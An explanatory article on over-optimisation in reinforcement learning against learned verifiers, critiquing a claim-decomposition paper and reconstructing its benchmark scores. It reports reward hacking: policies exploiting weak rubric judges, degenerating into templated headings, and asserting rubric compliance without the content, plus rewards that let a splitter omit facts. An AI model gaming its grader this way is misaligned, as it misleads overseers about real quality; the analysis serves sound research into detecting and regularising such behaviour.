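# Over-optimising a model against a learned verifier, and regularising it with supervised fine-tuning and auxiliary objectives

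## Training a model against a learned verifier

A large language model first learns by predicting text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A fixed rule can grade arithmetic or programming, for instance by comparing the answer with a known result or running software tests. No such rule exists for judging whether a summary is faithful or a medical explanation is sound, so the grader for these tasks is usually a second trained model, called a *learned verifier*.

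The verifier's score is only a proxy for the quality that developers care about. *Over-optimisation* means pushing the score so far that this quality stops improving or falls. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in automated fact-checking, in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. When a model learned to split sentences into checkable claims using only a verifier's verdicts as feedback, it began to split them more coarsely. This helped on data like its training data and hurt elsewhere. *Regularisation* is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting the score too closely. Two common forms are imitation of good examples and extra rewards.

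### Policies, verifiers and test data

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. For language models, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the state at each step as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so we can treat the policy as a probability distribution π(y | x) over complete outputs y given an input x.

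Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, trains the policy to reproduce example outputs written by people or a stronger model. The loss is the negative log-probability of each example token, with no separate term for whether the whole answer is correct. SFT before reinforcement learning is called a *warm start* because it sets the policy's starting point but adds nothing to the later objective.

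A learned verifier takes an input and an output and returns a score. It may be a reward model trained on pairs of answers that people have compared, a classifier that estimates whether evidence supports a claim, or a general language model that marks an answer against a checklist (a *rubric*). A reward is *verifier-only* when this score is its only measure of quality, apart from a format check.

*In-domain* data resemble the training data, and *out-of-domain* data differ from them in source, topic or form. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the company DeepSeek. The model's reinforcement learning used only questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, so every other test counted as out-of-domain. Scores rose on all of these other tests. Training against a learned score can therefore harm performance outside the training domain, but does not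 always do so.

### One GRPO update

The same paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many experiments on this subject use. In an invented example of GRPO, a policy has to split a sentence into claims. It samples four outputs for the same input: two fine splits, one medium and one coarse. The verifier scores them 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95.

GRPO computes each output's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean score, 0.85, from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, about 0.061. The advantages are −0.82 for each fine split, 0 for the medium one and +1.63 for the coarse one. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the coarse split more likely and those of the fine splits less likely. The medium split contributes nothing. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability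 beyond a narrow band around its value at sampling time, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The policy then samples new outputs and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, compared with four in this example.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the gaps between scores. Had the scores been 0.800, 0.800, 0.805 and 0.815, with a tenth of the spread, the advantages would have been exactly the same. A tiny preference in the verifier therefore affects the policy as much as a large one, provided it is consistent. Magomere and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing, which keeps the size of the gap. If all outputs in a group score the same, every advantage is zero, so, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the penalty described next still changes the policy. The verifier also cannot score fine splits once the policy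 has stopped sampling them.

### What the KL penalty aims at

Most versions of this training charge the policy for moving away from a *reference model* π₀, usually the model as SFT left it. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over outputs drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on outputs that the reference seldom produces. With s for the verifier's score and β for the price of moving, training maximises

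average of s(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix one input, treat the probability of each output as a variable, and require the probabilities to sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s(y) − β · (log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Solving for π(y) gives

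π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(score/β). Physicists know the form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

Now suppose the reference model produces fine, medium and coarse splits with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the verifier scores them 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. The formula gives these policies:

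| | Fine | Medium | Coarse | Mean verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.845 |
| β = 1 | 0.477 | 0.301 | 0.222 | 0.848 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.474 | 0.884 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.989 | 0.949 |

The coarse split scores only 0.15 above the fine one. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of coarse against fine by exp(1.5), about 4.5. At β = 0.02, it multiplies them by exp(7.5), about 1,800. The mean score has then risen by about a tenth of a point, while the coarse split has gone from appearing one time in five to 99 times in 100. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) centres on this property. The odds between two outputs grow exponentially with the difference in their scores, so a policy that nearly always gives the same output can be the correct solution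 of the objective and doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the optimiser.

A β of 0.02 is also not extreme. *DeepSeekMath* set its KL coefficient to 0.04, but GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation. In the four-output example the standard deviation is 0.061, so the effective β is about 0.04 × 0.061, or 0.0025, in units of the raw score. This conversion is rough because the standard deviation changes as the policy does.

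*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that KL regularisation prevents collapse because the exponential is never zero, so the optimum keeps some probability on every output that the reference allows. This is mathematically correct, but the fine split in the bottom row has a probability of about 0.0014, so only about one in 180 groups of four samples would contain it.

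### Three failures

The formula contains only reference probabilities and scores, so whether the shift toward coarse splits does any damage depends on other facts. People often conflate three kinds of damage.

The simplest possibility is verifier error, meaning that the coarse splits do not deserve 0.95. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of error in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to mark answers against a rubric, and had three stronger models re-mark the same answers as judges. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training verifier had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three judges rejected. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong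 one, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Even a verifier that marks every criterion correctly can mislead if the rubric leaves something out. With the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges who rated the answers without it preferred the original model, citing losses in factual correctness, relevance and concision.

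In failed transfer, the verifier scores the training data correctly, but the preference the policy learns from it does not hold on other data. Suppose the coarse split is worth 0.95 in-domain but only 0.60 on another source, while the fine and medium splits keep their values. At β = 0.02, the policy's real quality then rises from 0.845 to 0.949 in-domain and falls from 0.775 to 0.603 on the other source. More accurate in-domain labels would not help, because they are already correct. The claim splitter of Magomere and colleagues fits this pattern better than it fits verifier error.

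A policy can lose variety without losing accuracy. Even if all the splits are equally good, the policy might still settle on one of them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes the usual symptom, in which the chance of solving a problem in one attempt goes up while the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds goes down. This matters when someone samples many answers and picks among them, and also for further training, which needs varied samples to compare.

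The formula alone does not predict that policies will narrow. As GX-Chen and colleagues note, if all acceptable outputs score the same, their exponentials cancel and their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that real policies narrow anyway because a real network usually cannot match the ideal distribution over all valid outputs. Among the policies the network can achieve, a small β favours whichever has the highest share of valid outputs, and the easy way to get a share near 100% is to learn a single valid output, token by token. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the reward-maximising objective itself, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

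Re-scoring in-domain outputs with a better judge reveals verifier error. Failed transfer shows up only on reliably labelled data from another source, and loss of variety shows up only when the experiment samples many outputs per input. Many experiments include only one of these three checks.

### Proxy score and true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the three OpenAI researchers let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and a policy then optimised the proxy. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial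 policy, the gold score followed

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score
- d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which means a later and gentler decline. The best-of-n curve, fitted on values of n up to 1,000, went on to predict results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some optimisation is wasted on the noise but the true score never falls. The curve turns down only when the proxy has errors of another kind. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better from data in which this was true, then be used to score a policy that writes ever longer answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall with only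 five possible outputs and no neural network. True reward starts at 0.31, reaches about 0.67 as probability moves away from common bad outputs, then drops to 0.40 as probability concentrates on rare, poor outputs that the proxy overrates.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says in its subtitle that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, which others dispute. The kind of error may partly explain the disagreement. Scattered errors mostly weaken the signal, but errors that correlate with a feature of the output, such as its length or coarseness, push the policy in a particular direction.

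Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far one can optimise given the data behind the verifier, a question the 2022 work had not fully answered. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* they prove, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They then tested how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slow growth. The fit was about as good when they applied the exponential formula above directly to sampled answers, and only slightly worse when noise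 flipped a third of the labels. This implies that each doubling of the verifier's data adds only a small, fixed amount to the KL divergence that a policy can usefully reach.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a rubric-marking judge, a kind that is now common but that neither earlier experiment used. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions, using a weaker judge for the reward. Every 20 steps, they had both that judge and a stronger one mark the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, an out-of-domain benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In-domain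 reward on the medical data still averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, so the problem would not have been visible from that number alone.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce this, because it would shift a curve without changing its shape. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change along with the policy, though the templated answers make that less likely. The run cannot separate verifier error from failed transfer, because the in-domain figure comes from the training judge. If that judge over-credits templated answers on new questions, it may well have over-credited them on the in-domain questions too.

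### Where a regulariser can enter

The optimum contains π₀, β and s, which makes it fairly easy to see what each remedy can change.

A warm start with SFT changes the initial policy, and also changes π₀ if the penalty is measured against the SFT model. Suppose SFT first brings the probabilities of the fine, medium and coarse splits to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, the coarse split then ends at 0.08 instead of 0.47, but at β = 0.02 it still reaches 0.95. The warm start therefore protects the policy only if the penalty is large enough or training stops before the policy gets near its optimum.

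The loss can include a KL penalty, or an imitation term that stays active during reinforcement learning. Evidence for the KL penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Many recent recipes omit the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and of Kimi's recent models do not use one, and that in one of Lambert's own projects a small penalty made collapse milder but lowered reward. The recent recipes rely mainly on rewards that a program can check, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

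Changing the reward changes s itself. If a checklist gave the three splits 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75, adding it to the verifier's score would bring all three to 1.70, and the optimum would equal the reference model at any β. No real checklist will cancel a verifier's preference exactly, and when another language model marks the checklist, training can exploit that model's errors too. Yang and colleagues instead drop a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half of the rubric raised the stronger judge's late-training score by 2 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the science one, with almost no change in in-domain reward.

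The last place to intervene is the verifier. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models among the usual methods, and repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *DeepSeekMath* also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, to keep its training data close to the outputs it had to grade. These repairs target verifier error directly. They help much less when the verifier was already accurate in-domain, or when the policy produces only one kind of correct answer.

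## A claim splitter trained only on a verifier's verdicts

In two of their runs, Magomere and colleagues trained a claim splitter with a verifier-only reward, which depended on whether the verifier's verdicts on the split claims agreed with a known label. The paper concludes that such a reward biases the splitter toward coarse splits and makes it generalise worse. The trained splitters did write fewer claims, but the evidence for worse generalisation is much weaker than the published scores suggest.

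### From a sentence to a verdict

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so many fact-checking systems split it into *subclaims*, short statements that can each be true or false. The splitter receives one sentence of the answer, the user's question and up to two sentences of context on either side. It drops anything uncheckable, replaces pronouns with names, notes relations such as cause or time order, and writes a list of subclaims. A retrieval system then searches Wikipedia or Google for evidence on each subclaim separately. The verifier reads each subclaim with its evidence and returns a probability that the evidence supports it. A fixed rule combines these probabilities into a single verdict of supported or not supported.

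The verdict can depend heavily on how a claim is split. In one of the paper's examples, a true sentence gives the actor Harrison Ford's date and place of birth and his parents' names and jobs. The pipeline accepted the sentence when the paper's final system split it into four subclaims. It rejected the sentence when FActScore, an older prompt, produced a long, repetitive list with entries such as "1942 is a year". It also rejected the sentence when VeriScore, another prompt, produced only four subclaims but misidentified Ford's father as a radio actress named Dorothy.

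The splitter, the only model being trained, is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The verifier is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model built to check claims against documents.

Lu, Ziems and colleagues made the roughly 2,300 training items for DyDecomp, an earlier splitting system, in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025). They started from biographies written by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which human annotators had already broken into single facts and labelled. They merged the facts in pairs, then merged the pairs, counting a merged item as true only if every fact in it was true. Magomere and colleagues trained on the two-fact and four-fact items. Their in-domain test for the runs discussed here has 300 two-fact items from PerplexityAI, so a splitter that recovered the original facts would write about two subclaims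 for each.

Magomere and colleagues trained the splitter with GRPO, sampling eight splits per input. They report 600 steps with 256 prompts per step for their main run, which would take the policy through the 2,300 items about 67 times. If the 256 counts sampled splits instead of prompts, the policy went through the items about eight times. Either way, it saw each item repeatedly and had many chances to fit the peculiarities of a small dataset.

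### Two rewards from the same verdicts

The paper compares two ways of turning the verifier's probabilities into a reward. For the *sparse* reward, the pipeline accepts a sentence only if every subclaim's probability reaches a threshold. The splitter receives a reward of 1 if that verdict matches the true label and 0 otherwise.

The *dense* reward keeps the probabilities. For m subclaims with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, and a label ℓ that is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, it is

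p̄ = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

reward = 1 − (p̄ − ℓ)²

Here p̄ is the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to a single low probability than an ordinary average is. The squared gap is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a probability forecast is from the outcome. When p̄ is 0.9, the reward is 0.99 if the sentence is true and 0.19 if it is false.

Both runs also include a small reward for format, with partial credit for using the right tags and producing a list that a program can read. Full credit requires at least one subclaim and no blank ones. Neither reward checks whether the subclaims cover the whole sentence, so a splitter could raise its reward on a true sentence by leaving out the one fact that the verifier is likely to reject.

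The dense reward gives GRPO more signal because it can distinguish between splits that lead to the same verdict, while the sparse reward scores them alike. Magomere and colleagues report that training with the dense reward was smoother, needed fewer steps and levelled off at a higher reward. The higher level is not informative by itself because the two rewards use different scales. Even a verifier that returned 0.5 for every subclaim would earn 0.75 under the dense reward.

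### Why fewer subclaims can score higher

The paper attributes the coarser splits to the verifier's preferences but does not work out how either reward would produce them. Arithmetic with invented probabilities, which is not in the paper, suggests a mechanism, but none of the paper's experiments test it.

Suppose a sentence is true, and the verifier passes each true subclaim with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Under the sparse reward, the sentence earns 1 with probability 0.95 if it is left whole. If the splitter cuts it into eight subclaims, the verifier has eight chances to wrongly reject one. All eight must pass to earn the reward, so the probability falls to 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

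The dense reward has no such penalty, since eight subclaims at 0.95 have the same geometric mean as one. Its pull toward coarse splits comes from false sentences. If the verifier gives a false sentence 0.3 when it is left whole, the reward is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. If the sentence is split into three, the verifier might give the two true parts 0.9 each and the false part 0.05. These scores identify the error almost perfectly, but the true parts raise the geometric mean to 0.34, which lowers the reward to 0.88.

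| Subclaims | True sentence, average sparse reward | False sentence, dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The right-hand column assumes one false part at 0.05 and all other parts at 0.9. Its values do not fall steadily, because a two-way split earns more than the whole sentence when a single true part does not dilute the false one enough. The dense reward favours the whole sentence over a two-way split only when the verifier already rejects it firmly, with a score below about 0.21. The penalty for very fine splits is large in any case.

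The sparse reward also favours some splitting, because splitting a false sentence isolates the error and makes a correct rejection more likely. If the verifier wrongly accepts a two-fact item with one false fact half the time, but accepts the false fact on its own only 30% of the time, splitting raises the chance of a correct rejection from 0.50 to about 0.72. For a true item, splitting lowers the chance of a correct acceptance from 0.95 to 0.90. With these numbers, leaving two-fact items whole produces more correct verdicts only if more than about 82% of them are true. The sparse reward should therefore strongly discourage very fine splits but only weakly discourage splitting a pair of facts in two.

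Published results for the same verifier lend the general idea some support. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, ran MiniCheck on 382 single claims from Wikipedia, with and without splitting. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck scored 80.0% on whole claims and between 71.1% and 76.8% with three splitting prompts. The lowest score came from the finest splits, at 3.9 subclaims per claim, which reduced the share of supported claims accepted from 73% to 53%. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier, had also found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting. Training a splitter on this verifier's verdicts for short Wikipedia-style sentences would therefore tend to favour leaving more of them whole.

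A direct test would take little compute. One could score a whole and a split version of each training sentence with the frozen verifier and see which version earns more under each reward, separately for true and false sentences.

### What changed after training

Magomere and colleagues compare the two verifier-only runs with the same model before training, given the same prompt. The out-of-domain test is FELM, a set of general-knowledge answers by ChatGPT. For this test, the retrieval system searches Google instead of Wikipedia. The scores are labelled macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of items placed in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of items in that class that the system finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the supported and unsupported classes.

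| Splitter | PerplexityAI macro-F1 | PerplexityAI subclaims | FELM reported macro-F1 | FELM subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no training | 67.46 | 2.00 | 68.57 | 5.05 |
| Sparse reward | 70.86 | 1.95 | 58.94 | 3.78 |
| Dense reward | 72.71 | 1.49 | 64.94 | 3.40 |

In-domain scores rose by 3.4 points with the sparse reward and 5.3 with the dense one, but scores on FELM fell by 9.6 and 3.6 points respectively. The paper interprets this as the policy moving toward the verifier's in-domain preferences at the expense of performance on other data. It recommends combining verifier feedback with imitation of a larger model and a quality checklist.

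Training substantially reduced the number of subclaims, even though the prompt instructs the model to divide each sentence into the smallest possible factual units. With the dense reward, the splitter wrote an average of 1.49 subclaims for two-fact items, so it left about half of them whole, assuming it never wrote more than two. FELM answers contain about 2.9 sentences each, so the model wrote roughly 1.7 subclaims per sentence before training, 1.3 after sparse training and 1.2 after dense training.

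How coarsely the models split claims doesn't explain their scores, though. On FELM, the sparse run split more finely than the dense run and still scored six points lower. On PerplexityAI, it wrote nearly the same number of subclaims as the untrained model but scored 3.4 points higher. If both differences are real, the sparse reward must have changed something about the subclaims other than their number, such as their wording or which facts they included.

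The splitter may have produced a lower count by merging facts into larger subclaims, which is what the authors mean by coarse, or by leaving some facts out. Omission is a real possibility because neither reward measures coverage. The authors asked human annotators to rate completeness, but only for the final system and competing splitters, not for the verifier-only runs. Rating even a small sample from those runs would show how much of the drop came from merging.

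Merging can cause errors. In another of the paper's examples, the final system did not split a sentence saying that Frederick Howard Taylor had attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honours there. The evidence mentioned the honours and Taylor's fellowship of the college, but not attendance there. The verifier accepted the entire sentence, which the dataset labels as unsupported. According to the paper, a further split might have helped, but the verifier was also at fault for treating a fellowship as attendance.

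### What the FELM scores measure

In *FELM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected answers from ChatGPT and had expert annotators mark the factual errors. Of the 184 answers in the general-knowledge part, 85 (46.2%) contain an error and count as unsupported, and the other 99 count as supported. The labels are somewhat uncertain, as two annotators agreed 81.5% of the time in this part, the lowest rate of the benchmark's five domains.

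There are so few answers that one can check what the reported scores mean, and the FELM column appears to contain F1 for the supported class alone, not macro-F1. Magomere and colleagues copied some baseline scores from Hu and colleagues. The precision and recall in Hu and colleagues' tables show that the copied numbers are F1 for supported answers. For the final system, the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 56.37 and an F1 of 67.23. Judging 79 of the 99 supported answers and 28 of the 85 unsupported ones correctly would give both numbers to the second decimal if F1 refers to the supported class, whereas macro-F1 would be about 55. The PerplexityAI scores do fit macro-F1.

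A system that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 70.0 for the supported class, higher than any of the three splitters in the table. A fall in this score may therefore mean only that the system has started to reject more answers, some of them correctly.

The numbers of correct acceptances and correct rejections can be inferred from the reported scores. The class sizes are known, so only a few combinations of the two counts fit a score given to two decimals. For each splitter, only one of these combinations also gives a balanced accuracy in the range that other splitters reach on FELM with this verifier. The paper does not report these counts, and the inference assumes that the pipeline judged all 184 answers.

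| Splitter | Supported answers accepted (of 99) | Unsupported answers rejected (of 85) | F1, supported class | Balanced accuracy | Recomputed macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 99 | 0 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| Prompt, no training | 84 | 23 | 68.6 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Sparse reward | 61 | 38 | 58.9 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| Dense reward | 75 | 28 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 52.9 |

By this reconstruction, the pipeline accepted 146 answers with the untrained splitter, 132 after dense training and 108 after sparse training. After training, it wrongly rejected more supported answers and wrongly accepted fewer unsupported ones. These changes roughly cancel in macro-F1, which is about 53 in all three cases, but balanced accuracy falls by 1.6 points with the dense reward and 2.8 with the sparse one.

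Differences of that size are well within the sampling error. Balanced accuracy on 99 supported and 85 unsupported answers has a standard error of 3 to 3.6 points, so another set of 184 similar answers could easily reverse the order. F1 for the supported class has a standard error of 2 to 4 points. The sparse run's F1 drop of 9.6 points is more than twice the standard error of the difference, even treating the two scores as independent, so the shift toward rejection is probably real. The dense run's drop of 3.6 points is about as large as its standard error and could well be due to chance.

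These estimates account only for the choice of test answers. Reinforcement learning also varies from run to run, since the policy samples its own training data. Magomere and colleagues report one figure per configuration, with no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so the results can't rule out that two runs with the same reward would differ as much as the sparse and dense runs did. The in-domain gains are also uncertain, because a score near 70% on 300 items has a standard error of roughly 3 points. That makes a gain of 3.4 points weak evidence and a gain of 5.3 only moderately stronger, although testing every splitter on the same items removes some of the noise.

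### Why the verdicts moved toward rejection

DyDecomp, the earlier system, also made very coarse splits. Magomere and colleagues suggest that this does harm because a search based on a claim that mixes true and false parts is unlikely to find evidence against the false part, so the verifier accepts answers it should reject. In the reconstructed counts on FELM, however, the pipeline rejected more answers after verifier-only training, including many that were correct.

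Earlier tests of the same verifier on the same 184 answers show a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. When Hu and colleagues gave MiniCheck each FELM answer whole, it accepted 38% of the supported ones. With splits averaging five to nine subclaims, it accepted 77% to 81%. F1 for the supported class rose from 48 to about 68, but balanced accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% to between 56.3% and 59.0%. Splitting mostly made the pipeline accept more answers, without making it much better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

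A splitter that writes fewer subclaims should therefore lose some F1 on FELM simply because the pipeline accepts fewer answers. The dense run fits this account fairly well. The sparse run shifted further toward rejecting answers while splitting claims more finely, so it needs a further explanation, which may just be chance.

The rule for combining verdicts may also have contributed. On PerplexityAI, the pipeline rejects an item if any subclaim fails. On FELM, it takes the harmonic mean of the subclaim probabilities, which is the number of subclaims divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their probabilities, and accepts the answer if the result exceeds 0.5. Suppose the verifier gives one subclaim 0.2 and every other subclaim 0.9. With two subclaims, the harmonic mean is 0.33 and the pipeline rejects the answer. With eight, the mean is 0.63 and the pipeline accepts it. Adding true subclaims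 can therefore get an answer accepted on FELM despite a failed subclaim, whereas the PerplexityAI rule would reject it however many were added.

FELM therefore differs from the training data in topic, text length, source of evidence and scoring rule. A splitter could learn to suit the strict rule and then do worse under the harmonic mean even if the topics stayed the same. One could separate these causes without further training by rescoring the existing FELM outputs under the strict rule and the PerplexityAI outputs under the harmonic mean.

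## The same claim splitter with teacher examples and a quality checklist

Magomere and colleagues tried to stop the drift toward coarse splits in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the splitter to imitate a much larger model. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward based on another language model's check of each subclaim against a short list of requirements. Training with both additions restored fine splitting and raised in-domain scores, but the experiments cannot show which addition was responsible. On out-of-domain answers, the trained splitter did about as well as the same model with no training.

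### Imitating a larger model

The larger model, or teacher, was Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the splitter. Magomere and colleagues sampled 15,700 sentences, with their context, from answers that open models had written for two factuality benchmarks. The teacher split each sentence using the same prompt as the splitter. Discarding malformed outputs left 13,700 examples for training and 1,500 for testing. The paper describes no check that these splits were correct or complete. The researchers then trained the splitter for one pass over the training examples to reproduce both the teacher's written reasoning and its subclaims.

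The objective printed in the paper has no KL penalty to keep the splitter close to this warm start, so any protection against coarse splits could weaken with longer training.

Imitating the teacher moved the splitter toward the teacher's level of detail. On the two-fact PerplexityAI items, its average rose from 2.00 subclaims to 2.28, close to the teacher's 2.33. However, the teacher did worse than the untrained splitter on FELM, the out-of-domain test, with a published score of 67.23 compared with the splitter's 68.57.

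Other results on this kind of warm start are mixed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models on health and science questions, with a language model marking the answers against a rubric. In all six comparisons using Qwen models, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the model that became the claim splitter, reinforcement learning alone did better. It scored 0.602 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.526 when SFT came first.

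Wang and colleagues also found that, on science questions, a policy started with SFT increasingly stated that its answers met the rubric without supplying the required content. Late in training, a keyword search flagged such statements in 75% of its responses. When the judge rescored those responses with instructions to ignore the statements, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The policy may have learned this from its teacher, which was given the rubric when writing its examples. The claim splitter's teacher worked without the checklist, and the checklist's judge reads only the subclaims, not the reasoning before them. The splitter therefore had less opportunity to earn reward this way.

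### The checklist and its gate

A third model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judges every subclaim on five requirements.

| Requirement | Effect on the subclaim's score |
|---|---|
| It is one complete sentence making one verifiable proposition | Hard gate: the score is 0 unless the answer is yes |
| A reader without the question or context could use it to find the right evidence | Weight 0.40 |
| It names people, events and relations explicitly | Weight 0.30 |
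| It includes any necessary qualifiers, such as time, place or attribution | Weight 0.15 |
| It adds nothing absent from the question, context or sentence | Weight 0.15 |

If the judge cannot decide about names or qualifiers, that item drops out and the remaining weights are rescaled. The checklist reward for a split is the geometric mean of its subclaims' scores. The total reward is the unweighted sum of the checklist, format and dense verifier rewards, each of which ranges from 0 to 1.

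Suppose a split has four subclaims and one says "he" instead of giving a name. That subclaim fails on explicit names and probably on finding evidence too, so it scores 0.30. If the other three score 1, the geometric mean is 0.74. If that subclaim instead joins two facts, it fails the gate and scores 0, and the entire split gets 0 because a geometric mean multiplies the scores.

That penalty is far larger than the extra reward the verifier gives to coarse splits. In the previous section's invented example of a false sentence, the dense reward was 0.91 for the whole sentence and 0.88 for a three-way split. With a perfect judge, the checklist changes these totals to 0.91 and 1.88. If the judge passes each good subclaim only 95% of the time, the three-way split still averages about 1.74. Leaving the sentence whole would then give a higher average reward only if the judge wrongly passed it more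 than about 83% of the time.

The gate gives no credit for partial progress, though. A split with one compound subclaim among five scores zero, the same as a sentence left whole. Like the sparse verifier reward, the gate also discourages very fine splits, because every extra subclaim adds another chance of a wrong rejection.

The checklist is itself a learned verifier, and its gate requires a complete sentence, a verifiable statement and a single proposition. Such judges often make mistakes on requirements with several parts. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 53,000 cases in which a training verifier marked a criterion as met but all their stronger judges rejected it. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. This share was nearly the same for the weak and strong verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

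Some subclaims were still compound after training. In one of the paper's examples, the final splitter combined four facts into a single subclaim, that the musician known as Scientist had worked alongside four named people. Magomere and colleagues do not report how often their judge agrees with human readers about the gate, so the gate's strictness in practice is unknown.

A grammatical rule could replace the judge here. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a parser to flag any claim that contains an adverbial clause, a relative clause with its own subject, or two coordinated clauses that each have a subject and verb. In a manual check of 200 claims, the rule had a false-positive rate of 4%. It would flag the sentence about Frederick Howard Taylor from the previous section, which continues "where he received three high honors". It would miss the one about Scientist, because it deliberately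 allows lists of nouns. *CREDENCE* uses the rule to repair finished splits. If the rule served as a reward, the splitter could learn to exploit it.

### Omitted facts

No item on the checklist rewards covering every fact in the sentence. Magomere and colleagues name coverage as one of five properties of a good split, but they prompt the judge to assess each subclaim independently, so an omission cannot lower the score. The verifier reward does not measure coverage either.

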